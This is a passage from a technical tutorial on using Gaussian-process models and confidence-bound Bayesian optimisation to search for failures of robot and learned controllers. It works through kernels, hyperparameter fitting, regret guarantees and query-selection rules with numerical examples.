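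The queries are two length scales apart, which makes their correlation $e^{-2} = 0.135$. Multiplying by $\sigma_f^2 = 0.09$ gives the covariances:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0900 & 0.0122 \\ 0.0122 & 0.0900 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{y} - m\mathbf{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - m\mathbf{1}) = \begin{pmatrix} 2.57 \\ -2.57 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An offset of 1 is three length scales from the first query and one from the second, so its covariances with them are 0.0010 and 0.0546. The prediction is

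$$\mu(1) = 0.4 + 2.57 \times 0.0010 - 2.57 \times 0.0546 = 0.26.$$

The variance is 0.0900 − 0.0336 = 0.0564, so the standard deviation is 0.24. The same steps give the rest of the table. The last column is the chance of a negative margin under the model.

| Offset | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 1% |
| −0.5 (tried) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
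| 0 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 1% |
| 0.5 (tried) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 13% |

A straight line through the two results would reach zero at an offset of 1. The Gaussian process instead predicts a larger margin there than at 0.5, because its predictions return to the prior mean as they move away from the data. A high prior mean therefore makes unexplored regions look safe. Ghosh and colleagues set the prior mean to zero because they know nothing about the system in advance. For a safety margin, zero is the boundary of failure, so the model initially gives every unexplored region an even chance of failing. In the example, a prior mean of zero lowers the predicted margin at an offset of 1 to 0.08 and raises the chance of failure there to 37 per cent.

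Many programs first standardise the margins by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This also moves the failure threshold. If the margins average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a run fails when its standardised margin is below −2, and a tester who still looks for values below zero will count safe runs as failures.

### Kernels and length scales

Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel have derivatives of every order, which is a strong assumption about a robot whose feet hit the ground. The usual alternative is the Matérn 5/2 kernel. With $r = \|\delta - \delta'\|_2 / \ell$, it is

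$$k(\delta,\delta') = \sigma_f^2 \left(1 + \sqrt{5}\,r + \tfrac{5}{3}r^2\right) e^{-\sqrt{5}\,r}.$$

Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with the Matérn kernel are only twice differentiable, so they can bend more sharply than those from the squared-exponential kernel. At distances of one, two and three length scales, the squared-exponential correlations are 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01, and the Matérn correlations are 0.52, 0.14 and 0.03. The next table repeats the sensor example with other settings.

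| Kernel | Length scale | Margin at offset 0 | Margin at offset 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.25 | 0.40 ± 0.29 | 0.37 ± 0.30 |
| Squared exponential | 0.5 | 0.40 ± 0.18 | 0.26 ± 0.24 |
| Squared exponential | 2 | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |
| Matérn 5/2 | 0.5 | 0.40 ± 0.22 | 0.28 ± 0.26 |

The predictions here depend heavily on the length scale and only slightly on the kernel. With a length scale of 0.25, the two queries provide almost no information about the rest of the range. With a length scale of 2, the model has very little uncertainty about the margin at 0 and predicts a margin close to failure at 1.

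Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, recommend starting with either the squared exponential or the Matérn kernel, with a separate length scale for each variable, but caution that nobody has yet compared such choices systematically on control problems. For a controller with contacts or switches, the Matérn kernel is safer because it assumes less smoothness. Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017), in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead used a kernel derived from neural networks because it performed better than the squared exponential in their tests.

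### Fitting the settings

Testers rarely know the length scale in advance, so they estimate it from the recorded margins, along with the signal and noise variances. The standard method is to choose the settings that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that the model assigned to the recorded margins before seeing them. Writing $K_y$ for $K + \sigma_n^2 I$, its logarithm is

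$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{y}-m\mathbf{1})^\top K_y^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-m\mathbf{1}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log |K_y| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The first term rewards a close fit, and the second, which contains the determinant of $K_y$, penalises models flexible enough to fit almost any data. Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, shows that the marginal likelihood can have several peaks, each a different interpretation of the same data. A program that climbs to the nearest peak should therefore start from several points.

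Rasmussen and Williams illustrate two such interpretations in *Regression*. They generated data with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length scale at a wrong value and refitted the other settings. With a length scale of 0.3, the noise estimate fell to 0.00005 and the fitted function followed every wobble in the data. With a length scale of 3, the noise estimate rose to 0.89 and the fitted function smoothed away most real features as noise. The second case is easy to recognise in a deterministic simulator. Rerunning a query gives exactly the same margin, so a large noise estimate means the model is too smooth.

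The marginal likelihood clearly favoured the true settings in that example, but a search often starts with far less data. In the sensor example, with the other settings fixed, the log marginal likelihood is −2.46 at a length scale of 2, 0.07 at 0.5 and 0.13 at 0.25, and it keeps rising as the length scale shrinks towards zero. At zero, a query would give no information about neighbouring offsets, and the model would predict 0.4 ± 0.3 at every untried offset. Maximising the marginal likelihood leads towards this model because two margins on opposite sides of the prior mean look unrelated.

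More variables make this worse. Stenger and colleagues suggest starting with a few more queries than variables, for example four more. The reaching arm that Ghosh and colleagues tested has six variables, so the tester would start with ten queries. If the kernel has one length scale per variable, the tester must then estimate six length scales, a signal variance and a noise variance from ten margins. Stenger and colleagues recommend placing a prior distribution on these settings and maximising the product of that prior and the marginal likelihood. For scaled variables, a prior that favours length scales between about 0.2 and 2 would rule out the absurd answer in the sensor example. With so few margins, the prior largely determines the result, so the tester should try more than one prior.

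The work of refitting grows cubically because its main step, factorising $K_y$, takes about $n^3/6$ operations. For 200 queries that is 1.3 million operations, which take about a millisecond, although the fitting program repeats the step for every combination of settings it tries. For 20,000 queries it is 1.3 trillion. Rasmussen and Williams had 44,484 records of a robot arm's movements and resorted to an approximation based on 4,096 of them. Few searches with slow simulations make anywhere near 20,000 queries.

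### Leaving one query out

A model can match every recorded margin and still predict badly, so the tester needs to check it on results that it has not seen. Leave-one-out prediction removes one query, predicts its margin from the rest and compares the prediction with the recorded value. This does not require $n$ separate fits. If $\boldsymbol{\alpha} = K_y^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - m\mathbf{1})$, the prediction for query $i$ and its variance are

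$$\mu_{-i} = y_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{[K_y^{-1}]_{ii}}, \qquad \sigma_{-i}^2 = \frac{1}{[K_y^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

Each error divided by its standard deviation should lie between −2 and 2 about 95 per cent of the time. With 40 queries, about two values should fall outside that range. If ten do, the standard deviations are too small.

In the sensor example, leaving out the query at 0.5 gives a prediction of 0.43 ± 0.30, and the recorded 0.2 is within one standard deviation of it. With a length scale of 2, the prediction is 0.58 ± 0.14 and the recorded value is 2.7 standard deviations away, so just two queries cast doubt on that setting. With a length scale of 0.25, the prediction is 0.40 ± 0.30, which also passes. The check catches overconfidence more readily than excessive caution, so a tester should also look for standardised errors that are all close to zero.

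The shortcut keeps the settings from the full fit, as the software guide *Leave-one-out cross-validation and error correction* explains. Those settings depend partly on the omitted margin, so the check is slightly too favourable. The tester can also choose the settings using the leave-one-out errors, an approach that *Predictive Approaches for Choosing Hyperparameters in Gaussian Processes* develops as an alternative to the marginal likelihood.

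The search provides another check on the model, because the model predicts each new margin before the simulation runs. However, the search favours perturbations with low predicted margins, and some of those predictions are low by mistake, so the simulated margins will tend to be higher than predicted. A few extra queries at random perturbations give a fairer comparison.

### When a robot falls

The textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* describes the method as nearly unbeatable when the relationship is fairly smooth and the noise is fairly low. A robot's safety margin is often not smooth. For example, as a push grows, the lowest height of the torso may decline gradually from 1.0 to 0.9 metres, until a slightly larger push makes the torso hit the floor.

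Suppose a sensor offset between 0.65 and 0.75 makes the robot fall, with a margin of −0.3, while queries at 0.6 and 0.8 both passed with margins of 0.3. With the settings from the sensor example, the model predicts 0.30 ± 0.01 at 0.7, and the true margin is about 70 standard deviations lower. The Matérn kernel doubles the uncertainty to 0.02, but the true margin is still 28 standard deviations below the prediction. No sensible rule for choosing the next query would pick a point in this interval. Leave-one-out prediction will not reveal the problem either, because every recorded margin fits a smooth curve. Random queries or a shorter length scale give the search some chance of testing an offset in the interval.

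Researchers who use Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers have studied such jumps. *Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems* (2022) gives an example in which the cost changes abruptly at the border between stable and unstable behaviour. The model overestimates the cost near the border, so the search neglects the best setting, which lies there. *Joint Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Planning, Guidance, Control, and State Estimation* (2022), which tunes an underwater vehicle, advises against giving failed runs an arbitrary large cost, because that creates a jump that violates the kernel's smoothness assumption.

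*Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020) proposes a model for this situation, where a run provides a number if it succeeds and otherwise only the fact that it failed. One Gaussian process learns from both kinds of result, so it retains information about by how much each successful run avoided failure, which a pass-or-fail classifier would discard.

Someone tuning a controller wants to avoid failed runs, while a tester looking for one failure can stop at the first. In falsification, a sudden drop in the margin mostly causes harm before any run has failed, because the margins of the passing runs give no sign of it. A better remedy is to score something that changes before the robot falls, such as how far its centre of mass strays beyond its feet. If the search continues after a failure, the tester can also record every margin below −0.05 as −0.05. This shrinks the drop and keeps the sign,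 but the recorded margins no longer distinguish mild failures from severe ones.

### Noise and broken runs

A standard Gaussian process uses one noise variance for all perturbations. Many learned controllers and simulators involve randomness, and the resulting spread in the margin between runs can differ greatly from one perturbation to another. A gentle push might give margins within 0.01 of each other on every run, while a push near the limit gives 0.3 on one run and −0.3 on the next. A single fitted variance will be too large for the gentle push and too small for the hard one. The margins near the limit also fall into two clusters, which a Gaussian distribution describes poorly.

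The tester can check whether the noise varies between perturbations by rerunning a few of them several times, some with comfortable margins and some with narrow ones. If the spreads differ widely, the tester can give each perturbation its own noise variance, estimated from repeated runs. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation of the noise but may hide one fall among three successes, so it is better to keep the individual results. Fixing the random seed removes the noise, but the search then finds failures under only one sequence of random events.

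Extreme outliers are a separate problem. For example, a numerically unstable simulator may place the torso a kilometre underground. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025) prove that a single large enough error can shift a standard Gaussian process's predictions arbitrarily far, which leads GP-UCB, the confidence-bound search of Srinivas and colleagues, to choose poor inputs. Their remedy, RCGP-UCB, combines the search rule with a model that gives less weight to outlying results.

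The model compares each result $y$ with a central guess $g$, which may be the prior mean. If the two differ by no more than a threshold $L$, the result counts in full, exactly as in a standard Gaussian process. Beyond the threshold, the model multiplies that result's noise variance by

$$1 + \frac{(|y - g| - L)^2}{c^2},$$

where $c$ controls how quickly trust declines. A small correction to the recorded value accompanies this, but it is negligible for very large errors. Suppose one query returns a margin of −1,000. With the prior mean and signal standard deviation of the sensor example, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and $L = c = 1$, an ordinary Gaussian process predicts about −900 at that perturbation. The robust model predicts 0.39, almost the prior mean.

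Ezzerg and colleagues show that the average shortfall per query tends to zero if the number of outliers grows no faster than roughly the fourth root of the number of queries. For a second version, which updates the central guess during the search, they prove this only up to about the seventh root. In their experiments, the number of outliers grew as the cube root, which exceeds both limits. Standard GP-UCB did worst on a one-variable test function with deliberately corrupted results, and trailed the robust version when tuning an image classifier whose training sometimes crashed. On the test function without outliers, the robust and standard methods performed almost identically. On a simulated lunar lander with 36 variables, the robust versions did better than GP-UCB, but no method had settled after 300 queries.

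Ignoring surprising results is risky in a safety test, because a genuine failure after a long series of passes is also surprising. In the classifier experiment, crashes count as irrelevant accidents, whereas a tester of controllers is looking for them. Simple checks should therefore come first. If the specification requires the torso to stay above 0.7 metres and the floor is at zero, no genuine margin can be below −0.7, so the program can reject −1,000 without a statistical model. If a result is surprising but possible, the tester should rerun the test with the same seed and inspect the trajectory. If a robust model still seems necessary, its threshold should be wide enough for every physically possible margin to count in full.

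### One model for each requirement

A specification's minimum and maximum put kinks in the margin, which make it harder to model even if the robot never falls. Ghosh and colleagues avoid modelling the kinks by fitting a separate Gaussian process to each predicate, their name for one basic requirement written as a number. They update all the models after every query, then combine the predictions using the specification's minimum and maximum.

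Their reaching arm passes if it reaches the target or if it does not rotate unnecessarily, so its margin is $\max(\mu_1, \mu_2)$, with $\mu_1$ for the target and $\mu_2$ for the rotation. Suppose the models predict −0.10 ± 0.05 for the target and 0.30 ± 0.10 for the rotation. Subtracting two standard deviations from each prediction gives −0.20 and 0.10, and the larger of the two, 0.10, is a lower bound on the whole margin. The bound holds because a minimum or maximum selects one of its inputs, so if each predicate is above its own bound, the margin must be above the combined bound. The search uses this combined bound to choose its next query.

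A small test shows the benefit. Ghosh and colleagues searched for the value of $w$ between 0 and 10 that minimises

$$\max(\sin w + 0.65,\; \cos w + 0.65).$$

The lowest value is −0.057, at $w = 3.93$, where the two curves cross. The function is negative over only 1.6 per cent of the range. Each search started from five random points and ran for 50 iterations. With separate models for the sine and cosine, all 15 searches settled on the minimum after about 5 iterations. With a single model of the maximum, the searches needed over 35 iterations, and 5 of the 15 never found the minimum. In one example, the true minimum lay outside the single model's 95 per cent interval, and the search settled on a point with a positive value. The test suits the separate models unusually well, because both curves are smooth and the only failure is at the kink where they cross.

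The tests on learned controllers are more realistic. Ghosh and colleagues gave each method 200 queries on the reaching arm and repeated the comparison 10 times. Separate models consistently found more failures than a single model, and random testing found none in three of the repeats. Separate and single models differed much less in the severity of their worst failures, with average margins of −0.1283 and −0.1212 respectively, so a tester who needed only one bad failure would have gained little from separate models. The specification is lenient, since an arm that never moves passes it.

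For the car in a valley, the specification requires the car either to reach the goal quickly, or to stay near its starting point and keep its speed within bounds. The margin is therefore $\max(\mu_1, \min(\mu_2, \mu_3))$. Ghosh and colleagues tested two policies, one trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and the other with DDPG, again with 200 queries and 10 repeats. For the PPO policy, separate models found far more failures than the alternatives, while the single model found fewer than random testing. They explain that the single model was so inaccurate that its suggestions were worse than random choices. For the DDPG policy, separate models again did best, and the single model did about as well as random testing.

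For the PPO policy, the average worst margin was −0.5435 with separate models, −0.3902 with a single model and, as printed, −0.04379 with random testing. The last figure has an extra decimal place, which suggests a misprint for −0.4379. If so, random testing found more failures than the single model, and more severe ones. If the printed figure is right, it found more failures but much milder ones. Either way, the result shows that a surrogate can make a search worse than having none, so the tester should run some random queries as a comparison.

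Silvetti and colleagues found a similar benefit independently. In their toy problem, one requirement is smooth but comes close to failing near zero, while the other has two narrow dips elsewhere. With a single model, the search wasted queries near zero and needed 55 evaluations on average, against 17 with separate models. Their method differs in that it combines the probabilities that each requirement holds, multiplying them when all the requirements must hold, which assumes that the models' errors are independent. The additional models also take time. On one requirement for a car's automatic transmission, their full method needed 8.5 simulations on average, against 13.6 for an earlier GP-UCB method, but the total time rose from 4.1 to 9.1 seconds because the simulations were too quick for the savings to offset the extra modelling.

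Separate models do not remove every kink. The earlier quadcopter rule requires that, at every moment, either the battery is high enough or the height is low enough. Different halves may hold at different times, so the rule's margin cannot be calculated from one battery score and one height score for the whole flight. Even a simple requirement such as "always stay above 0.7 metres" contains a minimum over time, and a fall still causes a jump. The method also needs the value of each predicate after every run, so a tester whose simulator returns only the final margin has to use a single model.

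## Choosing the next test with a confidence bound

After each run, the Gaussian process gives every perturbation a predicted margin $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The confidence-bound rule then picks the perturbation whose margin could plausibly be the lowest:

$$\delta_t = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mu_{t-1}(\delta) - \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(\delta).$$

The subscript $t$ numbers the queries, and $t-1$ means that the model uses the results of all earlier queries. The multiple $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ sets the weight given to uncertainty. Srinivas and colleagues write $\beta$ for the square of the multiple, whereas Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, and the tutorial *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) use it for the multiple itself. A tester who copies "$\beta = 4$" from a paper should check whether it means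 a multiple of 2 or 4.

### Five offsets and three multiples

In the sensor example, the tester had run offsets of −0.5 and 0.5 and recorded margins of 0.60 and 0.20. The table gives the lower bound at five offsets for three choices of the multiple.

| Offset | Prediction | Bound, multiple 0.1 | Bound, multiple 2 | Bound, multiple 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.54 ± 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.06 | −0.32 |
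| −0.5 (tried) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.40 ± 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.04 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 (tried) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.26 ± 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.21 | −0.59 |

With a multiple of 2, the search tests an offset of 1, but with a multiple of 0.1, it repeats the test at 0.5. The simulator is deterministic, so the run returns 0.20 again and the model does not change. The search then keeps running the same test until it has used all its runs. Any multiple above about 0.26 prevents this.

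Suppose the run at 1 has a margin of 0.10. With a multiple of 2, the refitted bounds are 0.05 at −1, 0.13 at 0 and 0.10 at 1. The search therefore tests −1 next, at the opposite end of the range, although the model predicts a comfortable margin of 0.53 there.

### What the regret guarantee promises

Srinivas and colleagues judge a search by its regret. The regret of one query is the gap between its margin and the lowest margin anywhere in the budget, $\varphi^*$. The cumulative regret adds up these gaps:

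$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\varphi(\delta_t) - \varphi^*\big).$$

The tester cannot compute the regret $R_T$ without knowing $\varphi^*$, but an upper limit on it is still useful because the lowest margin found is always within the average regret, $R_T/T$, of $\varphi^*$. If the worst perturbation has a margin of −0.1, the search has found a failure once its average regret drops below 0.1.

The limit depends on how much the queries can reveal about the margins. Srinivas and colleagues measure this by the information gain, the reduction in the model's uncertainty:

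$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_{t-1}^2(\delta_t)}{\sigma_n^2}\right).$$

With a prior standard deviation of 0.3 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the first query gains 1.15 nats of information. It reduces the standard deviation at that perturbation to 0.09, so a second query there gains only 0.32 nats. A query at a distant perturbation still gains 1.15 nats. The maximum information gain, $\gamma_T$, is the most information that any $T$ queries could provide.

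Their basic theorem covers a finite set of $|D|$ perturbations whose margins really are a draw from the Gaussian process, with the kernel and noise known. Let $p$ be the accepted chance that the confidence bounds fail somewhere (most papers call it $\delta$), and set

$$\beta_t = 2\log\!\left(\frac{|D|\,t^2\pi^2}{6p}\right).$$

Then, with probability at least $1-p$, the regret satisfies

$$R_T \le \sqrt{C_1\, T\, \beta_T\, \gamma_T} \quad \text{for every } T, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma_n^{-2})},$$

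in units where the prior standard deviation is at most 1.

The proof first shows that the confidence bounds hold for every perturbation in every round with probability at least $1-p$. Under the model, the chance that a true margin lies more than $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations from its prediction is at most $e^{-\beta_t/2}$. Summing this limit over all the perturbations gives $6p/(\pi^2t^2)$ for round $t$, and summing over all rounds gives $p$.

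If the bounds hold, a query's regret is at most the width of its confidence interval. The chosen perturbation has the smallest lower bound, so that bound is at most $\varphi^*$, and the perturbation's true margin is at most its upper bound. With a multiple of 2, the interval at an offset of 1 runs from −0.21 to 0.74, so a query there has a regret of at most 0.95.

A query can therefore have a large regret only where the standard deviation is large, and such a query provides a lot of information. Since $T$ queries can provide at most $\gamma_T$ information in total, few of them can have a large regret. The squared regrets add up to at most $C_1\beta_T\gamma_T$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the bound on $R_T$.

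The theorem's constants make its bound very loose. If the sensor example has noise of 0.1 and $p = 0.1$, then after 100 queries spread over only five offsets, the theorem limits the average regret to about 1.0, more than three times the prior standard deviation of the margins. Lowering that limit to 0.1 takes more than 40,000 queries, although a few dozen repeated runs at each offset would settle the question. Srinivas and colleagues say they did not optimise the constants. A tester can conclude from the theorem that the rule will eventually test any promising region, but cannot use it to decide how many simulations to run.

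### More variables and rougher kernels

For a continuous range of perturbations, a similar theorem holds with a larger $\beta_t$ that grows with the number of variables $d$. The growth of $\gamma_T$ then depends on the kernel. With the squared-exponential kernel, Srinivas and colleagues show that it grows no faster than $(\log T)^{d+1}$, so the limit on average regret behaves like

$$\sqrt{\frac{(\log T)^{d+1}}{T}}.$$

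They describe this dependence on dimension as surprisingly weak, because $d$ affects only a power of a logarithm. That is right for extremely long searches, but the expression gets worse with more queries until it peaks at $T = e^{d+1}$, and only then falls. The peak is at about 1,100 queries for the six variables of Ghosh and colleagues' reaching arm, and at about 60,000 for ten variables.

Matérn kernels allow rougher functions, so each query gives less information about nearby inputs. For these kernels, Srinivas and colleagues bound the regret by roughly $T^{(\nu+d(d+1))/(2\nu+d(d+1))}$, where $\nu$ measures smoothness and equals 2.5 for the Matérn 5/2 kernel. *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism* (Wang and Zhang, 2023) reports a tighter bound on the information gain, proved in 2021, which lowers the exponent to $(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)$. For the Matérn 5/2 kernel,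 the table shows the factor by which the number of queries must grow under each exponent to halve the guaranteed average regret, ignoring logarithms.

| Variables | Factor with the 2009 limit | Factor with the 2021 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 21 | 7 |
| 6 | 460,000 | 21 |
| 10 | 70 trillion | 64 |

The algorithm is the same in both columns, so most of the growth in the first came from the proof. Roughness still matters, since lowering $\nu$ from 2.5 to 1.5 raises the six-variable factor in the last column from 21 to 64. The theorem of Srinivas and colleagues for continuous ranges also requires $\nu$ to be above 2, so it does not cover 1.5.

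### Margins that are not random draws

A simulator's margins are a fixed function of its inputs rather than a random draw, so Srinivas and colleagues prove a second guarantee for fixed functions. It holds for every function whose norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is at most some number $B$, and the only randomness is in the noise. The RKHS norm measures how sharply a function varies relative to the chosen kernel, so a function that changes a lot within one length scale has a large norm. Neither guarantee covers the other, because functions drawn from the Gaussian process are rougher and almost always have an infinite norm.

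The fixed-function version originally needed enormous multiples. Chowdhury and Gopalan reduced the multiple to

$$B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \log(1/p)\big)},$$

where $R$ limits the size of the noise. With $B = 1$, $R = 1$, an information gain of 5 and $p = 0.1$, the multiple at the 100th query is 5.1. The 2009 formula gives about 700. Chowdhury and Gopalan ran both on functions built to satisfy the assumptions, and the smaller multiple clearly reduced the regret.

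With a deterministic simulator, the noise term vanishes and the multiple is just $B$. The same holds for the formula that Ghosh and colleagues use for learned controllers, which adds up one such limit for each requirement. The choice of $B$ then determines what the search can find. In the sensor example, the smoothest function through the two recorded margins has a norm of about 1.0. For the robot that passes with a margin of 0.3 at offsets of 0.6 and 0.8 but falls at 0.7 with a margin of −0.3, any function through the three points has a norm of at least 70 under the same kernel. That matches the roughly 70 standard deviations between the model's prediction and the fall, since without noise the true margin cannot be more than $B$ standard deviations from the prediction.

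Setting $B$ to 2 therefore assumes that no such fall exists. With $B$ at 70, the lower bound at an offset of 1 is about −16, and the search does little except fill the largest gaps. A tester cannot determine the right value for a black box. Srinivas and colleagues suggest guessing a value and doubling it, but the tester still needs some sign that the guess was too small. The most practical sign is that the model predicts the omitted queries badly.

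### Tighter bounds since 2023

For rough kernels, the fixed-function guarantee did not hold in every dimension. Srinivas and colleagues say that their results give sublinear regret in any dimension, meaning that the average regret shrinks to zero. But according to Wang and Zhang, the fixed-function result for Matérn kernels requires $\nu > d(d+1)/2$, where $d$ is the number of variables, and the Matérn 5/2 kernel meets this condition only for one variable.

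*On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) closed this gap by increasing the model's noise parameter as the search goes on. The regret then grows no faster than $T^{(\nu+2d)/(2\nu+2d)}$, which is sublinear for any number of variables. No method can guarantee slower growth than $T^{(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)}$. For two variables and $\nu = 2.5$, the exponents are 0.72 and 0.64.

Wang and Zhang argue that the difference is probably a real weakness of the algorithm. They construct a function that is flat except for one small bump and consider all the places where a similar bump could have been. The confidence bounds make the search keep checking those places after it has found the real bump. If the multiple and the assumed noise grow as in the 2023 analysis, their lower limit on the regret has the same exponent, 0.72. This matters less to a tester than to someone running a website or a power station.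 Cumulative regret adds a penalty for every query away from the worst case, but a tester looking for a failure loses only time on those queries and stops once one of them fails.

Two other papers claim faster rates. *On Improved Regret Bounds In Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Noise* (2024) assumes a fixed function and Gaussian noise, and removes a factor of about $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ from the limit. Wang and Zhang cite later work but still list the 2023 rate as the best they know of, so it is too early to treat the faster rate as settled. For functions drawn from the Gaussian process, *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves a rate of about $\sqrt{T}$ and conjectures that it is nearly the best possible. The constants in that rate depend on the particular function drawn, which a tester does not know.

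### How large the multiple should be

In the sensor example, there are five offsets and the next query is the third. With $p = 0.1$, the formula of Srinivas and colleagues gives

$$\beta_3 = 2\log\!\left(\frac{5 \times 9 \times \pi^2}{0.6}\right) = 13.2, \qquad \sqrt{\beta_3} = 3.6.$$

For a six-variable grid with five values per variable, the multiple of the standard deviation is 6.8 at the 200th query. A multiple this large makes the search explore almost everywhere before it follows up a near-failure.

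The formula is conservative for two reasons. It counts every perturbation as a separate chance for the bounds to fail, although neighbouring margins are strongly correlated and their bounds mostly fail together. It also requires the bounds to hold simultaneously in every round of an endless search, so $\beta_t$ keeps rising. A tester with 200 queries can accept an occasional wrong bound, since it usually wastes only one or two simulations.

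Practitioners therefore use smaller multiples. Srinivas and colleagues found by cross-validation that dividing $\beta_t$ by 5 improved the search in their experiments. This reduces a multiple of 3.6 to 1.6. Ramezani and colleagues used a multiple of $\sqrt{0.125\log(2j+1)}$ at simulation $j$, which is 0.49 at the third simulation and only 0.97 at the thousandth.

These small multiples are risky when the model's length scale is too long, because the standard deviations are then too small and a small multiple makes the search even more overconfident. Srinivas and colleagues tuned theirs partly on functions drawn from the same kernel that the search used, so the standard deviations were correct for those functions. A multiple of 2 is a sensible start, but the tester should raise it or refit the model if leave-one-out errors are often larger than two standard deviations.

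Another option is to draw the multiple at random. Inatsu (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization of Robustness Measures Using Randomized GP-UCB-based Algorithms under Input Uncertainty*, builds on a 2023 method called IRGP-UCB, which draws a fresh $\beta_t$ for each query:

$$\beta_t = 2\log\!\left(\frac{|D|}{2}\right) + \xi_t.$$

Here $\xi_t$ comes from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and so has a mean of 2. For the five offsets, the multiple is never below 1.35 and exceeds 2.5 only about one time in ten. The multiple does not grow during the search, because the guarantee covers the average regret over many searches and no longer requires all the bounds to hold in a single search. It still depends on the size of the grid. For the six-variable grid, the average $\beta_t$ corresponds to a multiple of about 4.5, which is less than 6.8 but more than most practitioners would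 choose.

### Finding the lowest bound

With five offsets, the program can find the lowest bound by comparing five numbers. With several continuous variables, finding it is another optimisation problem, and the bound usually has many local minima, one near each good result and one in each large gap. Ghosh and colleagues suggest two methods. The first, DIRECT, divides the box of perturbations into smaller and smaller boxes and needs no derivatives. The second runs a gradient-based optimiser from many random starting points.

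The second method works even when the simulator has no derivatives, because the program differentiates the surrogate rather than the simulator. If the budget is a ball, the program can draw starting points evenly inside it and keep each optimisation within the boundary. Ghosh and colleagues' combined bound for several requirements has kinks where the optimiser may stall, so finding its minimum takes more starting points.

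The optimiser does not have to find the exact minimum of the bound. If it returns a perturbation whose bound is 0.01 too high, the proof still holds, with at most 0.01 of extra regret for that query. Missing a whole region is worse, so the number of starting points should grow with the number of variables.

### Several simulations at once

A tester with eight processors wants eight perturbations at a time, but the rule gives only one. The eight perturbations with the lowest bounds would usually be nearly identical.

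The program can update the standard deviation before a running simulation finishes, because the formula does not use the recorded margins. It treats the predicted margin as the simulation's result, which leaves all the predictions unchanged and reduces the uncertainty around the pending query. In the sensor example, with offset 1 already running and a multiple of 2, the bound is 0.08 at offset 0 and 0.06 at offset −1. The second processor therefore tests −1, which the original table ranked behind 0.

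Eight processors would cut 200 ten-minute simulations from 33 hours to about 4. The saving in queries is smaller, because each batch of eight relies on results from the previous batch. If a run takes only a few seconds, the tester may do as well with simpler methods that run in parallel without coordination.

### Expected improvement and Thompson sampling

Several of the best-known attacks on controllers used expected improvement instead of a confidence bound. Xiong and colleagues used it against walking robots, and Boloor and colleagues used it to choose the lines painted on a road. Wabersich and Toussaint note that earlier worst-case searches with Gaussian processes also relied on it. The success of those attacks is therefore not evidence for the confidence-bound rule specifically.

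Expected improvement asks how far, on average, a run would beat a target $b$, usually the lowest margin so far, counting a run that fails to beat it as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}(\delta) = (b-\mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\mathrm{pdf}(z), \qquad z = \frac{b-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and pdf is its density. In the sensor example, with $b = 0.20$, expected improvement is 0.067 at an offset of 1, 0.012 at 0 and 0.008 at −1, so this rule also tests an offset of 1. The rule doesn't require choosing a multiple of the standard deviation, and in a deterministic simulator it never repeats a query, because expected improvement is zero at inputs already tested.

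The rules can still lead to different tests. Suppose the lowest margin so far is 0.06 and the candidates are the earlier pushes A (0.05 ± 0.02) and B (0.15 ± 0.10).

| Rule | Push A | Push B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, multiple 2 | 0.01 | −0.05 | B |
| Expected improvement on 0.06 | 0.014 | 0.010 | A |
| Probability of a margin below 0 | 0.6% | 6.7% | B |
| Expected improvement on 0 | 0.00004 | 0.003 | B |

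The usual form of expected improvement selects A because A's margin will probably be slightly smaller than the lowest found so far. But A is very unlikely to fail, and a slightly smaller positive margin is of little use when searching for a failure. Setting the target to zero until the first failure is found fixes this without any drawback.

The third row is itself a rule, called probability of improvement. With a target of zero, it picks the perturbation most likely to make the controller fail on the next run. It is greedy because it ignores how a passing run could help choose the remaining tests.

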